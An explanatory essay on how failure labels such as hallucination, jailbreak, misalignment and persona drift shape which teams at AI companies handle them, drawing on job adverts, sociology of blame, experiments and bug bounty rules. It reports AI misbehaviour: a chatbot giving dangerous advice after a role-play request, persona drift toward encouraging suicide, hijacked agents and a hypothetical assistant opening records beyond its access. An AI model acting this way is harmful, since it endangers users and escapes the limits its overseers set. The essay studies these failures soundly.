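# How labels such as hallucination, jailbreak, misalignment and persona drift affect who fixes AI failures

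## The four labels, the teams and the question

When an AI system fails in public, reporters, researchers and the company that runs it all need a word for what went wrong. Four common ones are hallucination, jailbreak, misalignment and persona drift. Each implies a different cause, and so suggests a different repair and different staff to carry it out. It is harder to establish whether the label influences who takes up the problem, since a company may assign the work for other reasons and choose the label afterwards.

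An invented case shows how much the four labels can differ. A hardware retailer runs a shopping chatbot on its website and rents the underlying language model from an AI developer. A customer keeps the chatbot open for two hours while she clears mould from a bathroom. Early on, she tells it to skip the safety notices and talk like her uncle, a builder who never bothered with them. Later she talks about her divorce. Around the ninetieth message, she asks whether she can add vinegar to the bleach to speed up the cleaning, and the chatbot replies, in the uncle's voice, that the mixture is perfectly safe. She mixes them, which produces chlorine gas, and she spends the night in hospital.

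All four labels fit the same transcript. Someone who calls this a hallucination is pointing at the false sentence, and the obvious repair is to supply true ones by connecting the chatbot to the manufacturers' safety sheets or making it look up every question about mixing chemicals. Someone who calls it a jailbreak is pointing at the customer's instruction about the safety notices, and the retailer will want a filter that catches such instructions, perhaps with a warning to her account. Calling it misalignment means that the model learned in training to please the person in front of it, even when the pleasing answer was dangerous, so the developer has to train it differently. Calling it persona drift means that the model slid out of its usual careful character over the two hours, so the retailer should limit the length of conversations or the developer should find a way to keep the character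 stable.

### What the labels mean

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines a hallucination as a plausible but false statement that a model produces. The article summarizes a research paper of the same title by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), which mentions another common definition, text with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. In the bleach case, if the model picked up the vinegar tip from a home-repair forum, its answer was false but grounded in its training data, so it was a hallucination only under the first definition.

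Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to training and testing. Facts that follow no pattern are hard to learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays after its first stage of training. They argue that later training doesn't fix this because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so models score better by guessing. In OpenAI's example, a test of factual questions, the older o4-mini answered wrongly 75% of the time and declined to answer 1% of the time. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered wrongly 26% of the time and declined 52% of the time, but was right about as often (22%, against 24% for o4-mini). The retailer could reduce wrong answers by renting the newer model, but it could not have made that improvement itself.

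A jailbreak is a user's deliberate attempt to make a model produce what its rules forbid, so the label depends on the user's intent. The customer asked the chatbot to drop its safety notices, and it did, but she only wanted a less fussy assistant and had no interest in chlorine. Anyone reading the transcript can see what she asked for but has to infer why.

Misalignment is model behaviour that departs from what the model's developers or users intended, and that the speaker attributes to what the model learned in training. Writers disagree about whose intentions count, and some include those of a community or society at large. On the broadest readings, the term includes hallucination, since nobody intended the false sentence and training produced it. Some researchers use the term this way. Kalai and colleagues call the tests that reward guessing "misaligned", and their example of an "aligned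 model" is one that signals its uncertainty and never hallucinates. An OpenAI job advertisement, *Researcher, Alignment Science*, lists hallucination as a failure for the alignment team to measure, alongside scheming (a model's covert pursuit of its own ends) and reward hacking (scoring well in training without doing the task).

Persona drift is a model's slide, often over a long conversation, away from its trained assistant character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured it in *The Assistant Axis*. They prompted three openly available models to play 275 characters and recorded their activations, the numbers a network computes as it produces text. They then subtracted the average for the characters from the average for the default assistant, which gave a direction in activation space. A model's position along that direction indicates how far it has moved from the assistant. In one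 test, Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily away from the assistant during a long conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, and ended by encouraging suicidal thoughts. When the researchers kept the activations within a normal range, the models gave fewer harmful replies and their abilities did not suffer.

Their results complicate the bleach case. Practical how-to questions kept the models in character, while emotional disclosures pulled them out of it, so if the chatbot drifted, the talk of divorce is a more likely cause than the mould. But Lu and colleagues also found that the same direction governs how well persona-based jailbreaks work, in which the user gets a model to break its rules by having it play someone else. Holding the activations in range helped against these jailbreaks too. The request for the uncle's voice could therefore count as a jailbreak or as the start of a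 drift, depending on the user's intention, though the mechanism inside the model may well be the same. Lu and colleagues also conclude that training ties a model only loosely to its assistant character. Misalignment is therefore a third possible label, because people usually use it to mean a weakness left over from training.

### Who can change what

AI companies seldom publish organisation charts, but job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI, the makers of the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT, show roughly which staff control what. An advertisement is good evidence of what a company wants a team to do, but weaker evidence of what the team did about a particular failure.

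A product team builds and runs the application around a model. Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Web Product* describes a team responsible for the core of the Claude.ai website, including the interface and Claude's connections to outside tools. Product staff also write much of what the model reads before the user types anything. Anthropic's *Product Designer, Evals & Prompts* lists the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) and the tool descriptions that determine whether Claude runs a search. According to OpenAI's *Engineering Manager, Model Flywheel*, a product engineering group there manages the release of new models into ChatGPT and monitors them, so it can presumably withdraw a bad one. In the bleach case, the product team belongs to the retailer. It can add the safety sheets, rewrite the prompt or limit the length of a chat, but it cannot retrain the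 model because the retailer only rents it.

Trust and safety teams write and enforce the rules of use. Anthropic's Safeguards team, described in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), writes the usage policy and runs classifiers, which are models that monitor conversations for particular kinds of violation. When a classifier flags a conversation, the team's systems can add instructions to Claude's system prompt or, in a few cases, stop the reply. Staff can also warn users and close accounts. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans on appeal. At OpenAI, a round-the-clock operations team handles urgent cases. OpenAI's *Global Safety Response Operations Analyst* describes analysts who manage some of these incidents and are expected to draw lessons for the policy, product, model behaviour and detection teams.

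Alignment teams study and change what a model has learned to do. Anthropic's alignment researchers develop methods and data for training Claude, work on its ideal "assistant" persona and investigate its unintended actions. OpenAI's alignment science researchers rely mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and a reward signal strengthens the behaviour that scored well.

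These three kinds of staff could handle the bleach case between them, but once a chatbot can act, a security team is also needed to protect computer systems and respond to intrusions. Suppose the retailer gives its assistant a login to the stock system, and the assistant opens other customers' records while looking for a discount. The security team has to revoke the login and find out what the assistant reached. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security* lists what such a team looks after: computing clusters, data centres, networks, and the access routes to user data and to a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anthropic's detection and response engineers lead the work on incidents ranging from outside attacks to insider threats. The same four labels could still describe why the assistant opened the records, but neither a filter nor a new training run would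 revoke its login. After Claude models got into real computer systems in 2026, Anthropic announced its changes under the title *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

The companies' own descriptions do not support a neat division in which product teams handle hallucinations, trust and safety handles jailbreaks, and alignment handles misalignment and persona drift. Before the 2024 US election, Anthropic's Safeguards team, which does trust and safety work, worked with an outside institute to learn when Claude might give outdated information, a factual problem closely related to hallucination. The team's fix was a change to the interface, a website banner that pointed voters to a reliable source.

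OpenAI's structure is at least as complicated. Its abuse-prevention engineers work in the product engineering department, according to OpenAI's *TLM, Integrity*, an advertisement for their manager. OpenAI has an Alignment department, but its *Researcher, Misalignment Research* places a misalignment team in a separate department, Safety Systems. That department also includes the Preparedness team, which OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* makes responsible for keeping security measures and safeguards against misuse and misalignment on track. The team hiring in OpenAI's *Agent Post-Training, Personality* also trains models for factuality, so the same people might handle both hallucinations and persona drift. Product and training work overlap too. The job in OpenAI's *Product Manager, Core Models* involves shaping training data, and Anthropic has advertised for a product manager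 to help its alignment staff define Claude's character.

### Three explanations

If certain labels do tend to go with certain teams, so that failures called "jailbreaks" mostly lead to filters and bans, there are at least three possible explanations.

People may decide who handles a failure based on its label. For example, a support agent files the bleach case as a jailbreak, so it goes to the trust and safety team, which builds a filter because that is the kind of fix it can make. Under another label, the same transcript would have gone to a different team. This is the routing explanation, and theories of how names assign responsibility give some reason to expect it.

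The team may also determine the label. On this ownership explanation, the complaint reaches the retailer's product staff simply because the customer wrote to the shop, and they call it a hallucination because that is the name for a problem they know how to fix.

Or the label and the choice of team may both follow from the technical cause. An engineer asks the chatbot the bleach question in a fresh conversation, without mentioning the uncle or the divorce, and gets the same wrong answer. Jailbreak and persona drift now seem to be poor descriptions of the failure, and limiting the length of chats seems a poor fix. The finding has settled the label and narrowed the choice of team, and a different label would not have changed who fixes the failure.

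Anthropic's description of its own triage gives some support to this common-cause explanation. Anthropic's *Cross-functional Prompt Engineer* advertises a job leading the response to behavioural incidents across all of the company's products. The successful candidate should have a feel for which problems are "promptable versus requiring model-layer changes". That distinction sorts failures by the repair they need, and a person could make it without using any of the four labels. Similarly, the team described in OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* has a standing process for collecting real failures and turning them into training signals. Where such arrangements work as described, the label has little effect on who fixes a failure.

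They probably do not cover everything. OpenAI's *Research Program Manager, Alignment* mentions safety priorities that "don't otherwise have an owner", and a name could matter most for a problem without an owner. A name may also matter more when the failure crosses from one company to another. The retailer cannot examine the model's training, so the developer first learns of the trouble through the retailer's description.

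Counting which labels go with which repairs cannot show which of the three explanations is right, because all three predict the same counts. Knowing when a label was first used helps somewhat. If the customer used the word in the complaint, before anyone had investigated, it did not come from the team's diagnosis. Public statements are less useful because they often appear after the engineers have finished, and a press office may pick a word that no engineer used.

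The strongest evidence comes from cases where someone renames a failure while its facts stay the same. Say the retailer and the developer call a failure a hallucination in March and persona drift in June, without running new tests in between. If the work then passes to another team and a different repair follows, that considerably strengthens the routing explanation. If the other team had already taken over in May, the new label looks like a result of the handover. If neither the team nor the repair changes, the label probably had no effect, at least inside the company. If the renaming came with a new finding, such as the engineer's fresh conversation, the common-cause explanation accounts for it and the case shows little about the effect of labels.

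Cases where the label changes but knowledge of the failure does not are scarce, because people mostly rename a failure after learning something about it. The next best evidence comes from two organisations that describe the same event differently at the same time, though they usually also differ in what they can change. Experiments can avoid that problem by assigning labels at random, but their subjects are individual readers rather than companies.

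Any of these tests requires knowing the route a failure takes from the first report to the team that handles it. A route is documented when the company states which team did the work or publishes a procedure that assigns it. The procedure is weaker evidence, because staff may not have followed it. Most public incidents have neither, so an outsider has to infer the route from the remedy, meaning what the company changed afterwards.

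How reliable such an inference is depends on the remedy. A closed account is fairly strong evidence that trust and safety acted, and a revoked login is fairly strong evidence that security did. A new line in a system prompt is almost no evidence for any particular team. At Anthropic alone, product designers write system prompts, the cross-functional prompt engineer writes them for each new model, and Safeguards can add to them while a conversation is running. New training is nearly as ambiguous, since at OpenAI the alignment, agent safety and post-training teams all do it. Using the label to identify the team would be circular. For example, inferring from the retailer's use of "hallucination" that the product team fixed the bleach answer, and then counting the case as a hallucination that went to the product team, assumes the link between label and team that is in question.

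## Why a name can assign responsibility: theories and experiments

The routing explanation needs a reason why a failure's name would change who acts on it. Sociologists and political scientists worked on that question decades before chatbots existed, mostly by studying problems such as drink-driving, pollution and industrial disease.

### How a harm becomes someone's responsibility

The sociologist Joseph Gusfield's *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981) uses drink-driving in the United States as its main example. A fatal crash has many causes. The driver was drunk, but perhaps no bus ran to the bar, and a sturdier car might have saved the passengers. American officials and researchers mainly blamed individual drivers for such deaths, so they favoured arrests and warnings and gave much less attention to buses.

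A group owns a public problem, in Gusfield's sense, when it has the authority to define it. Protestant churches once owned the problem of alcohol in America and lost much of that authority after Prohibition. The owner doesn't have to be the one who fixes the problem. Gusfield separates causal responsibility (who or what caused the problem) from political responsibility (who has to do something about it). A definition can settle the cause in a way that makes it seem natural for a particular party to be responsible for acting.

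People seem to treat responsibility for causing a problem differently from responsibility for treating it. *How Citizens Think about National Issues* describes a study in which residents of Suffolk County, New York, filled in questionnaires before and after watching videotapes about poverty, racial inequality, crime and terrorism. On all four issues, their views about who was responsible affected their opinions, even after allowing for party and social class. They generally thought badly of whoever they believed had caused a problem and well of whoever they expected to treat it. If that carries over to AI, a company has an incentive to choose a label, such as "jailbreak", that places the cause elsewhere and makes the company responsible for the fix.

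Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, divide an injured person's path to a dispute into naming, blaming and claiming. Naming means realising that an experience was an injury. Shipyard workers who had installed insulation for ten years took trouble breathing for granted, and asbestosis became an acknowledged disease and a basis for compensation only when they stopped taking it for granted. Blaming means attributing the injury to somebody's fault. *Social Psychology and the Emergence of Disputes*, which builds on this scheme, adds the belief that the person or body at fault is obliged to put the injury right. Claiming means asking them to put it right.

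Most injuries never lead to a claim. According to Felstiner and colleagues, people who blame themselves are less likely to see an experience as an injury, or to complain about it if they do. If the customer in the bleach case decides she should have known better than to mix cleaning products, she may never write to the retailer, and then no team would have a complaint to label.

Naming in this sense is broader than choosing a label, since she can know that the chatbot injured her without having heard the word "hallucination". "Jailbreak" belongs mostly to the second step, because it includes a judgment about fault. If the retailer replies that she had jailbroken its assistant, she may start to blame herself and drop the complaint. The label would then have affected the route, leaving hardly any trace in the company's records.

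A court, agency or mediator that takes a complaint also changes it, because its rules determine which facts are relevant, who takes part and what remedies are available. Felstiner and colleagues give the example of people injured by a defective product who want the manufacturer to change how it makes the product. Courts award only money for unintentional injuries of this kind, so the victims' aim shifts from safety to compensation. A complaints desk that could only issue refunds would change the complaint in the bleach case in the same way, whatever the failure was called.

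### Stone's four causal stories

In a 1989 Political Science Quarterly article on causal stories, the political scientist Deborah Stone dealt more directly with the choice between competing explanations. Stone sorts these stories by whether a person directed the action and whether anyone intended the result. The story is one of accident if neither is true and one of intent if both are. In a story of inadvertence, a deliberate action has an unintended result. In a mechanical story, someone intended the result, but a machine, or a person behaving like one, brought it about.

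*Developing Causal Stories*, a section of a public administration textbook, gives examples of all four kinds of causal story. Hurricanes are accidents. Cigarette makers who kept selling after they had evidence of harm are an example of intent. The No Child Left Behind Act, a 2001 American school reform, was meant to close achievement gaps but inadvertently led schools to teach to the test and neglect art and history. Officials who apply a policy without using their own discretion are a mechanical cause. So are faulty machines, such as the alert system that officials blamed for the slow correction of a false missile warning in Hawaii in 2018.

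Stone argues that people fight over these stories because explaining a problem as something other than an accident makes somebody answerable for it and can give somebody else the authority to fix it. People who could be blamed therefore tend to argue that the problem was accidental or inadvertent, while their opponents argue that it was intentional.

"Hallucination" sounds like an accident, since nobody chose the false sentence and the word suggests something that happens to a system. Critics object to the word partly for this reason. But Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations partly to tests that reward guessing, and people designed those tests. Inadvertence therefore fits better than accident, at least until a company knows about the effect and keeps using the tests.

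"Jailbreak" fits the story of intent, with the user as the villain. It fits the bleach case poorly, because the customer meant no harm. Even when the user is malicious, that story explains only part of the event, because the attempt works only if the developer has left a weakness, presumably by inadvertence.

Calling a model misaligned implies that its makers did not want the consequences, so misalignment is another case of inadvertence in Stone's typology. It resembles a mechanical cause, but Stone's definition of that category, as *Developing Causal Stories* quotes it, covers things without a will that are "designed, programmed, or trained by humans to produce certain consequences". When researchers use the term for scheming, they attribute something like intent to the model itself. Stone's typology has no category for that, because every intention in it belongs to a person.

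Persona drift also begins as an accident, a gradual change that nobody directed. The label gives the least guidance about who should act. The customer kept talking, the retailer set no limit on the conversation, and the developer had tied the model only loosely to its character. Lu and colleagues have shown how to measure and restrain the drift, so a developer who does neither can less easily call it an accident.

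So three of the labels can end up classed as inadvertence, and even a jailbreak is partly inadvertent. Evidence that someone could have foreseen the failure moves them into that category, and such evidence may turn up under any label. In Stone's terms, a label mostly sets where the argument starts.

### Experiments on wording and blame

These theories rest largely on case studies. *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), by the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky, is the best-known attempt to test the effect of wording by experiment. Participants read a short report, with statistics, about rising crime in an imaginary city called Addison. One version described crime as a beast preying on the city, and the other described it as a virus infecting the city. The researchers then asked participants what Addison should do.

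In the first experiment, with nearly 500 participants, more than 70% of those who read about a beast proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences. About 55% of those who read about a virus did so, and more of them suggested social reforms. When asked what had influenced them, only about 3% of participants mentioned the metaphor, and most pointed to the statistics. In a later experiment, the metaphor came at the end of the report and made no difference, which suggests that it works by affecting how people interpret the facts that follow. If AI labels work the same way, the label in the first complaint should matter more than the one in the company's final statement.

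But the effect may not be real. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014), Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers ran four follow-up experiments with a neutral version of the report as a control, and in two of them they also asked for people's preferences before the reading. They found that the metaphor had no effect, and that reading about crime made people favor enforcement more whichever version they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with further experiments in which the effect reappeared, and argued that public opinion about the possible answers had shifted since the original study.

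The crime experiments suggest that one word can change which remedy some readers choose under some conditions, but the effect is fragile. They are also only loosely comparable to AI labels. Calling crime a "beast" only hints at a cause, whereas calling an AI failure a "jailbreak" more or less states one. The AI label might therefore have a stronger effect, but these experiments can't show whether it does.

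Changing the events has much larger and more consistent effects than changing the name. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American participants about an imaginary AI system that hacks hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on several scales, including how much it caused the losses and how much it was to blame. In the first of five studies, 50 people read that a user had asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI had decided by itself to rob the bank. They rated the AI at 80 for causing the losses and the user at 42. The standardised effect size (the average gap divided by its standard deviation across participants) was 0.78.

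The second study, with about 160 people, varied who had thought of the crime. The third, with another 160, swapped the roles, so an AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. The average blame ratings were as follows.

| What happened | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person tells the AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 |
| Person asks for money, AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
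| AI sets itself the goal and decides to hack | 49 | 73 |
| AI tells the person to hack the bank | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, person decides to hack | 94 | 26 |

Between the first two rows, the person's blame falls by 1.36 standard deviations and the AI's rises by 0.86. Both differences are large and in the direction the labels would lead us to expect, with more blame for the user when the case looks like misuse and more for the system when it looks like misalignment. Giving the AI its own goal as well, in the third row, added nothing. The last two rows show that people judge a human more harshly than a machine for the same decision.

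None of the vignettes in these studies used the words "misuse" or "misalignment", so the results concern the facts those labels usually describe. The wording was also not entirely neutral, because the version in which the user asks for the crime calls him "a malicious user", while the version in which the AI decides on it calls him "a user". The adjective could explain some of the gap, though the difference in what he asked for is probably the main reason.

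The fourth study added the developer. In the misuse version, the developer had discovered in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks and released it anyway. Participants rated the user's blame at 88, the developer's at 78 and the AI's at 49. In the other version, the developer had skipped adequate testing, and participants rated the developer and the AI about equally as causes of the losses. The developer's ratings for cause and blame did not differ significantly between the two versions. A company that calls a failure a jailbreak may lead people to blame the user more without much reducing its own blame, at least if they know that it had ignored a warning.

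Adding the developer also lowered the user's causal rating in the version where the AI chose the crime, from 51 in the second study to 38. The rating fell even though the new story made the user look worse by mentioning that he had left the AI running unsupervised while he went grocery shopping.

The fifth study comes closest to changing only the description of the AI. Carro and Lagnado kept the request and the theft the same but described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and an agentic tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the crime, the user's blame rating was 28, down from 50 in the second study. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility over however many parts they read about. The two groups were recruited separately and differed in average age (45 against 38), so the comparison is weaker than one between randomly assigned groups.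 Still, the drop is big enough to suggest that people would blame the customer less after reading an incident report about "the language model and the shopping agent" than after reading one about "the chatbot".

Blame is only one way users respond to a failure. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) studied what users want to hear afterwards. In a preregistered experiment, 162 people watched a chatbot make three mistakes: it invented an academic citation, gave a confusing reservation time and suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who liked problem-solving. After each mistake, they chose between pairs of apologies. The apologies either said only "I'm sorry", explained the cause or acknowledged the harm. The correction that followed was always the same.

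Participants preferred the explanation for the reservation and the acknowledgment of harm for the career advice, where some saw the explanation, which mentioned biases in the training data, as an excuse. The invented citation, a typical hallucination, produced no clear preference. The explanation did best against the bare apology, but the p-value of 0.04 missed the threshold of about 0.017 that the researchers had set to allow for multiple comparisons. Naming a technical cause therefore helped in one case, backfired in another, and had an unclear effect for the hallucination.

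The participants' comments are more useful for the question of who should act. After the invented citation, about 20% wrote that their trust would depend on how the chatbot performed in future, another 20% accepted that AI makes mistakes, and 15% planned to change how they used it. Only 4% blamed the user. After the biased advice, 12% blamed the programming and 9% the training data, two explanations that don't appear among the coded reactions to the citation. Participants seem to have regarded the invented citation as something to work around and the bias as something that people had built in. Ashktorab and colleagues varied the mistake but never the label, and the conversation with the invented citation doesn't contain the word "hallucination", so participants were reacting to the failures themselves.

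They also found that participants would trust the chatbot more after the wrong reservation time than after the invented citation. Both errors are hallucinations under OpenAI's definition, so the label covers two failures that users judge differently.

### The people who assign the work

The participants in all these experiments were members of the public. They had no incident queue, no logs to check and no colleagues to pass a problem to. Their answers may help predict whom newspapers, customers and juries will blame, and a company may respond to that pressure. But those answers are much weaker evidence of how an engineer decides which team should handle a failure such as the bleach transcript.

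Research on professionals is closer to that decision. In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott describes occupations as competing for jurisdiction, the right to handle particular kinds of problem. Diagnosis is one of their main tools. A profession sorts a client's muddled complaint into one of its own categories, which connects the complaint to a treatment that its members provide. In the late nineteenth-century United States, clergy, neurologists and later psychiatrists competed over people's everyday unhappiness in this way, each group with its own account of what was wrong.

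On this view, an alignment researcher who calls the bleach answer misalignment is both describing it and claiming it as their own work, as is a trust and safety analyst who calls it a jailbreak. This fits the ownership explanation at least as well as the routing one, because the label comes from the team's existing expertise. Abbott also expects the boundaries to blur inside workplaces, where people do whatever needs doing and learn parts of each other's jobs. This blurring matches the overlapping teams at Anthropic and OpenAI better than a fixed division of labels would.

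Felstiner and colleagues make a similar point about professionals who "define the needs of the consumer", usually in ways that call for their own services. They also suggest that enforcement agencies may discourage disputes that require skills the agencies lack. The evidence they cite is mixed. Macaulay found that lawyers often persuaded customers that their complaints about products weren't worth pursuing. But in 67 of the 82 cases Cain observed, the client set the objective and the solicitor translated it into legal language. Professionals can evidently pass on a client's account of a problem without replacing it, as a support agent would by forwarding the customer's own words.

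Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel compared eight accident investigation manuals in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009). Every manual contained assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter, such as people, technology and organisation. Investigators who follow a manual tend to find the kinds of causes it lists, and those causes then typically become the problems to fix. An AI company's incident form could have the same effect. If it has fields for the prompt, the search results and the filter but none for the length of the conversation, investigators are unlikely to find persona drift.

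The same researchers then interviewed 22 Swedish accident investigators for *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010). Many investigations stopped at what the investigators called preventable causes, those for which a practical remedy was already available, so the remedy helped determine the cause. By the same logic, a retailer that can edit its prompt but can't retrain the model would keep finding that its failures are prompt problems. The interviews cover other industries and don't measure how often this happens, but unlike the blame experiments, they draw on people who investigate failures as their job.

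A company could test the effect of labels directly on AI staff. It could send the bleach transcript to its support and on-call engineers, randomly assigning each a subject line with "jailbreak", "hallucination" or no label, and record where they forward it. If the label affects who gets the work, the destinations should differ. The company could also let half of the engineers ask the chatbot the same question in a new conversation before forwarding the transcript. If the differences disappeared in that group, labels would matter only until somebody investigated.

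## Reporting channels that sort failures by label

Companies mostly keep their internal handling of failures hidden, but they publish their instructions to outsiders. The most detailed are the rules of bug bounties, programmes in which a company pays researchers who report flaws in its products. The rules set out which flaws qualify and where to send the others. Since the company writes them before any particular report arrives, where a failure is sent can depend on its label before anyone has examined it.

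### Google's rules

In 2023 Google published criteria for the AI flaws it would accept under its existing bounty program for abuse. One exclusion, listed under "prompt attacks", covers getting a product to produce forbidden, misleading or false content "in your own session". Google gave jailbreaks as the example, also included hallucinations, and pointed to a separate channel for content problems. In both cases, the person who typed the question sees the bad answer, but grouping them under "prompt attacks" is slightly odd because a chatbot can get a date wrong without anyone attacking it.

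Google did pay when there was another victim. A prompt injection (instructions an outsider plants in material the model will read) qualified if it was invisible to the victim and changed something in their account. Tampering with a model's training data qualified only if the model's output then changed a victim's account or data. Read literally, the rules offered no reward to a researcher who found that someone had corrupted the training data to make the model give dangerous cleaning advice.

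Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* give some of the reasoning. A security vulnerability is a loophole that needs a fix. An abuse risk comes from a feature that people can misuse, and Google usually wants to keep the feature and limit the misuse. A method for flooding Google Maps with fake reviews would qualify for a reward, but one business with suspicious ratings would not. A single dangerous answer about bleach resembles the one suspicious business. Google excluded jailbreaks even though a jailbreak is a repeatable method, like the one for flooding Maps with reviews. Rewards ranged from $100 to $13,337, depending on the likelihood and impact of the attack. Security engineers triaged the reports.

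*How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced Google's separate reward programme for AI in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the programme excludes jailbreaks and "alignment issues". TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes Google asking researchers to keep reporting both, but through the feedback function inside each product. TechRadar lists hallucinations among the excluded problems too.

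Google says a reward programme is the wrong format for content problems because it is meant to attract reports of security and abuse flaws and pay for them promptly. Content reports should also include the model used and the surrounding context, which the feedback function is meant to supply. The published material is vaguer about who reads content reports. Briefly's news digest *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* mentions "safety teams" without naming one.

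A researcher who reports an attack that alters a victim's account or data in a flagship product, such as Search or the Gemini app, can earn $20,000, or up to $30,000 with bonuses. Reporting a way to steal sensitive data from the same products can earn $15,000. Reports sent through the feedback function earn nothing. By the time of the announcement, researchers had earned more than $430,000 for reporting flaws in Google's AI products.

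At Google, a researcher reporting the bleach answer will therefore press the same button whether they call it a hallucination, a jailbreak or misalignment. The 2023 criteria don't mention persona drift, but it would presumably count as content too. The route depends on whether the report describes bad content or a security or abuse flaw.

Even the name of an attack may not settle whether Google will pay for a report of it. SecurityWeek lists prompt injections among the programme's exclusions, while TechRadar lists them among the flaws Google pays for. Both are probably right, because payment depends on what the attack achieves. An injection is a security problem if it empties someone's calendar, but a content problem if it makes Gemini write something rude.

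The common-cause explanation, in which the technical facts determine both the label and the team, doesn't fully account for this rule. Google made its diagnosis once, for jailbreaks as a class, and the rule now applies that diagnosis to each new report. If a particular jailbreak came from a simple bug that an engineer could fix in an hour, a researcher following the rules would still send it to the feedback function, so the label would have decided where that report went first.

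### What other companies pay for

OpenAI drew a similar line when it opened its security bounty in 2023. It asked people to report model safety issues on a separate form so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model. It gave a more technical reason for the separation, which was that these issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research, according to the page quoted by TechTarget. This is about as close as any of these companies comes to explaining why jailbreaks and broken login pages should go to different staff. The common-cause explanation fits well here because the reason concerns how the problem is repaired.

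OpenAI (2026) has since begun paying for reports of some risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities, through a Safety Bug Bounty launched in March. The program covers ways to hijack an agent (a model that acts on the user's behalf) through text planted by a third party, if the attack works at least half the time. It also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around account bans. SecurityWeek lists the Atlas browser and the coding tool Codex among the products included.

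Jailbreaks remain out of scope even in OpenAI's safety programme. OpenAI's example is a jailbreak that only makes the model use rude language or repeat what a search engine would find. The company may pay for other flaws, case by case, if they lead directly to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps", so payment again depends partly on whether somebody can fix the problem.

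OpenAI also reserves the right to move a report between its Safety and Security teams "depending on scope and ownership". This is one of the few published statements that a report can change teams after it arrives, and it gives some support to the ownership explanation. Rerouting also limits how much the researcher's label can matter, because someone who files a data leak as a safety issue will lose a few days at most if staff reroute it properly.

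Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026 covers infrastructure and code, and explicitly excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. The company asks people to email jailbreaks and other safety issues to a separate address, with enough detail to reproduce them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has a mode in which it edits files without asking, and other software on the machine may then run those files. Under the policy, Anthropic treats that as the responsibility of the user who turned the mode on, so it doesn't count as a vulnerability.

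Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* excludes content issues from its rewards too, but has researchers report them through the same security portal as everything else, where they select "AI derived harm". The exclusions include one narrow kind of hallucination, in which the output falsely indicates that the model ran code. They also include flaws in the OpenAI models on which Microsoft built Copilot, which researchers must report to OpenAI. Researchers therefore have to guess whether a fault lies in the model or in the product around it, though it often takes an investigation to find out.

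In a security file valid until June 2026, xAI assigned "prompt injection, jailbreaking, etc" to its AI Safety team and other product flaws to its security team. This is the clearest documented link between a label and the route a report takes, because the file names the team. The same label can lead to a different team at another company. At Microsoft, for example, a prompt injection that steals data would go to the security response centre. For its language models, Meta accepts only reports of privacy and security issues, such as the extraction of training data, and directs other feedback elsewhere.

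| Company | What the public bounties pay for | Where jailbreaks and similar content failures go |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Account changes, data theft, model theft and other security or abuse flaws in AI products | Feedback function in the product |
| OpenAI | Security flaws; hijacked agents, leaks and account abuse | Separate reporting channels for AI safety |
| Anthropic | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Separate email address for model problems |
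| Microsoft | Security flaws in Copilot, $250 to $30,000 | The same security portal, marked "AI derived harm" |
| xAI | Product security flaws, $250 to $20,000 | AI Safety team, by email |
| Meta | Privacy and security flaws, from $500 | Other feedback channels |

Some developers offer large rewards for certain jailbreaks. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. A universal jailbreak here is one that works on a whole set of test questions about biological risks. Researchers have to apply, and those accepted sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a similar scheme that offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of the company's safeguards on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities*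 (2025) compared seven developers and listed no bounty for model flaws at DeepSeek.

So OpenAI may pay nothing or $50,000 for a report labelled "jailbreak", depending on the subject matter and the reach of the technique. Its ordinary security bounty pays up to $100,000, according to DIGIT, which is twice the top reward for a jailbreak. The special schemes also weaken the argument that jailbreaks are unsuitable for bounties because nobody can fix them. Anthropic was testing a filter that it could improve, and a jailbreak that got past the filter helped with that. Companies seem willing to pay for jailbreaks when they have a particular defence to test and a team waiting for the results.

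The pattern extends beyond the largest companies. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. More than a third had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Three of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them, and one of the seven that mentioned hallucinations accepted reports of those. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it.

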